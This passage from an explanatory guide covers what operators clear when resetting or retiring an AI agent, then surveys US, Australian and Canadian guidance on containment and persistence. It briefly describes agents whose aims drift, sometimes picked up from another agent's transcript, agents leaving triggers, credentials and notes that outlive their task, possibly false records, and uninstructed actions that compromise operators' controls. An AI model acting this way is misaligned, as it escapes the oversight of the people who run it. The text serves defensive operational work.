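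### How much to clear for each purpose

Few resets need all this work. How much an operator should clear depends on why they are resetting the agent, and clearing too much has drawbacks.

| Purpose | What the operator must clear | What clearing more would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change of task | Conversation context; credentials, programs, triggers and resources that serve only the old task; commitments nobody wants | Tested procedures, users' preferences, shared logins and servers |
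| Suspected drift of aims | Conversation context; all stored memory; anything that runs by itself for the drifted aim; credentials the agent created; commitments it made for that aim | Sound infrastructure and logins that the operator issued |
| Incident | All six layers, including a rebuild of compromised machines | Evidence about what else the agent reached |
| Retirement | All six layers and the agent's identity | Business records, and knowledge a successor could use |

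The list may be very short for a routine change, especially if the agent has only edited files in one repository. The shop's change of task is also routine, but its agent could do much more, so the operator has to check every layer, even if some need no action.

When an operator suspects drift, the reset should treat text more strictly. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, models picked up drift from another agent's transcript. Even keeping only the early notes is risky, because the operator rarely knows exactly when the drift began. The operator can usually keep a database that the agent only used, if it contains no instructions for an agent.

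After an incident, the operator has to assume that the list is incomplete and that some of the agent's records may be false, so rebuilding a machine is safer than repairing it. The main danger of clearing too much is losing evidence, such as the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found among its preserved files.

A retired agent needs a thorough reset even though it has no successor to mislead, because once it stops, people may stop checking what it left behind, as with the dormant agents that Arrakis examined. On the day of retirement, the operator should revoke access, delete triggers, and name someone to answer outside parties. Invoices and other records that the business needs can go into an archive that no agent can read.

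### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed US advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. A "super intelligence agent" in this document typically combines a generative model with software that gives it tools, so the term covers ordinary agents too. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply" to businesses that deploy such agents. Johnson calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

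NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which would spare an operator much of the teardown. They also ask organisations to identify, map and restrict "potential persistence mechanisms" in internal and external systems. The shop's map would include the hourly job, the watcher and the function. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the later practices in order: collect and analyse evidence, shut down undesired activity, then verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The ten steps above also preserve evidence early and check the result before a new run.

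Containment is only part of a fresh start, because a sandbox that no agent can leave may still contain an earlier agent's notes. The US document lists credentials, infrastructure and the termination of agent activity, but none of its ten headings or ten technical controls mentions stored memory. An organisation could reasonably count a file of notes as a persistence mechanism, but the document doesn't prompt it to. The document covers commitments only indirectly, through the practice of coordinating with affected parties. It also concerns incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls. The shop's function would probably not qualify, since the agent built it to do its assigned job.

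Australia's criteria for government agencies come closer to describing a reset. An agency that shuts down an AI system must securely decommission or repurpose all the system's computing resources, including shared components. If the system includes agents, the agency must also shut down their processes, decommission their data and memory, and remove or repurpose their tools, logs and other resources. The criteria don't mention credentials, triggers or commitments. An agency should copy the logs before removing them, or it will lose the evidence it needs to find anything that remains.

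*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian guidance from November 2026, recommends testing the emergency shutdown procedure and using short-lived credentials that an organisation can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders responsible for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and agents, and it excludes production environments like the shop's.

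Canada's advice is mostly about running agents safely. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and five other national agencies issued joint guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry on 1 May 2026. The guidance's recommendations on identity and access management correspond to the credential layer, while those on oversight and adversarial testing apply to the whole system. The Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as able to automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". The shop's agent had a much broader job, which is partly why it left so much behind.

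Canada's national AI safety institute has also published guidance on keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. If an agent was well contained, the operator will have less to find outside its environment, but will still have to clear the notes and programs inside it.

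Official advice on incidents is likely to change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating SP 800-61 and doing more on monitoring and evidence collection.
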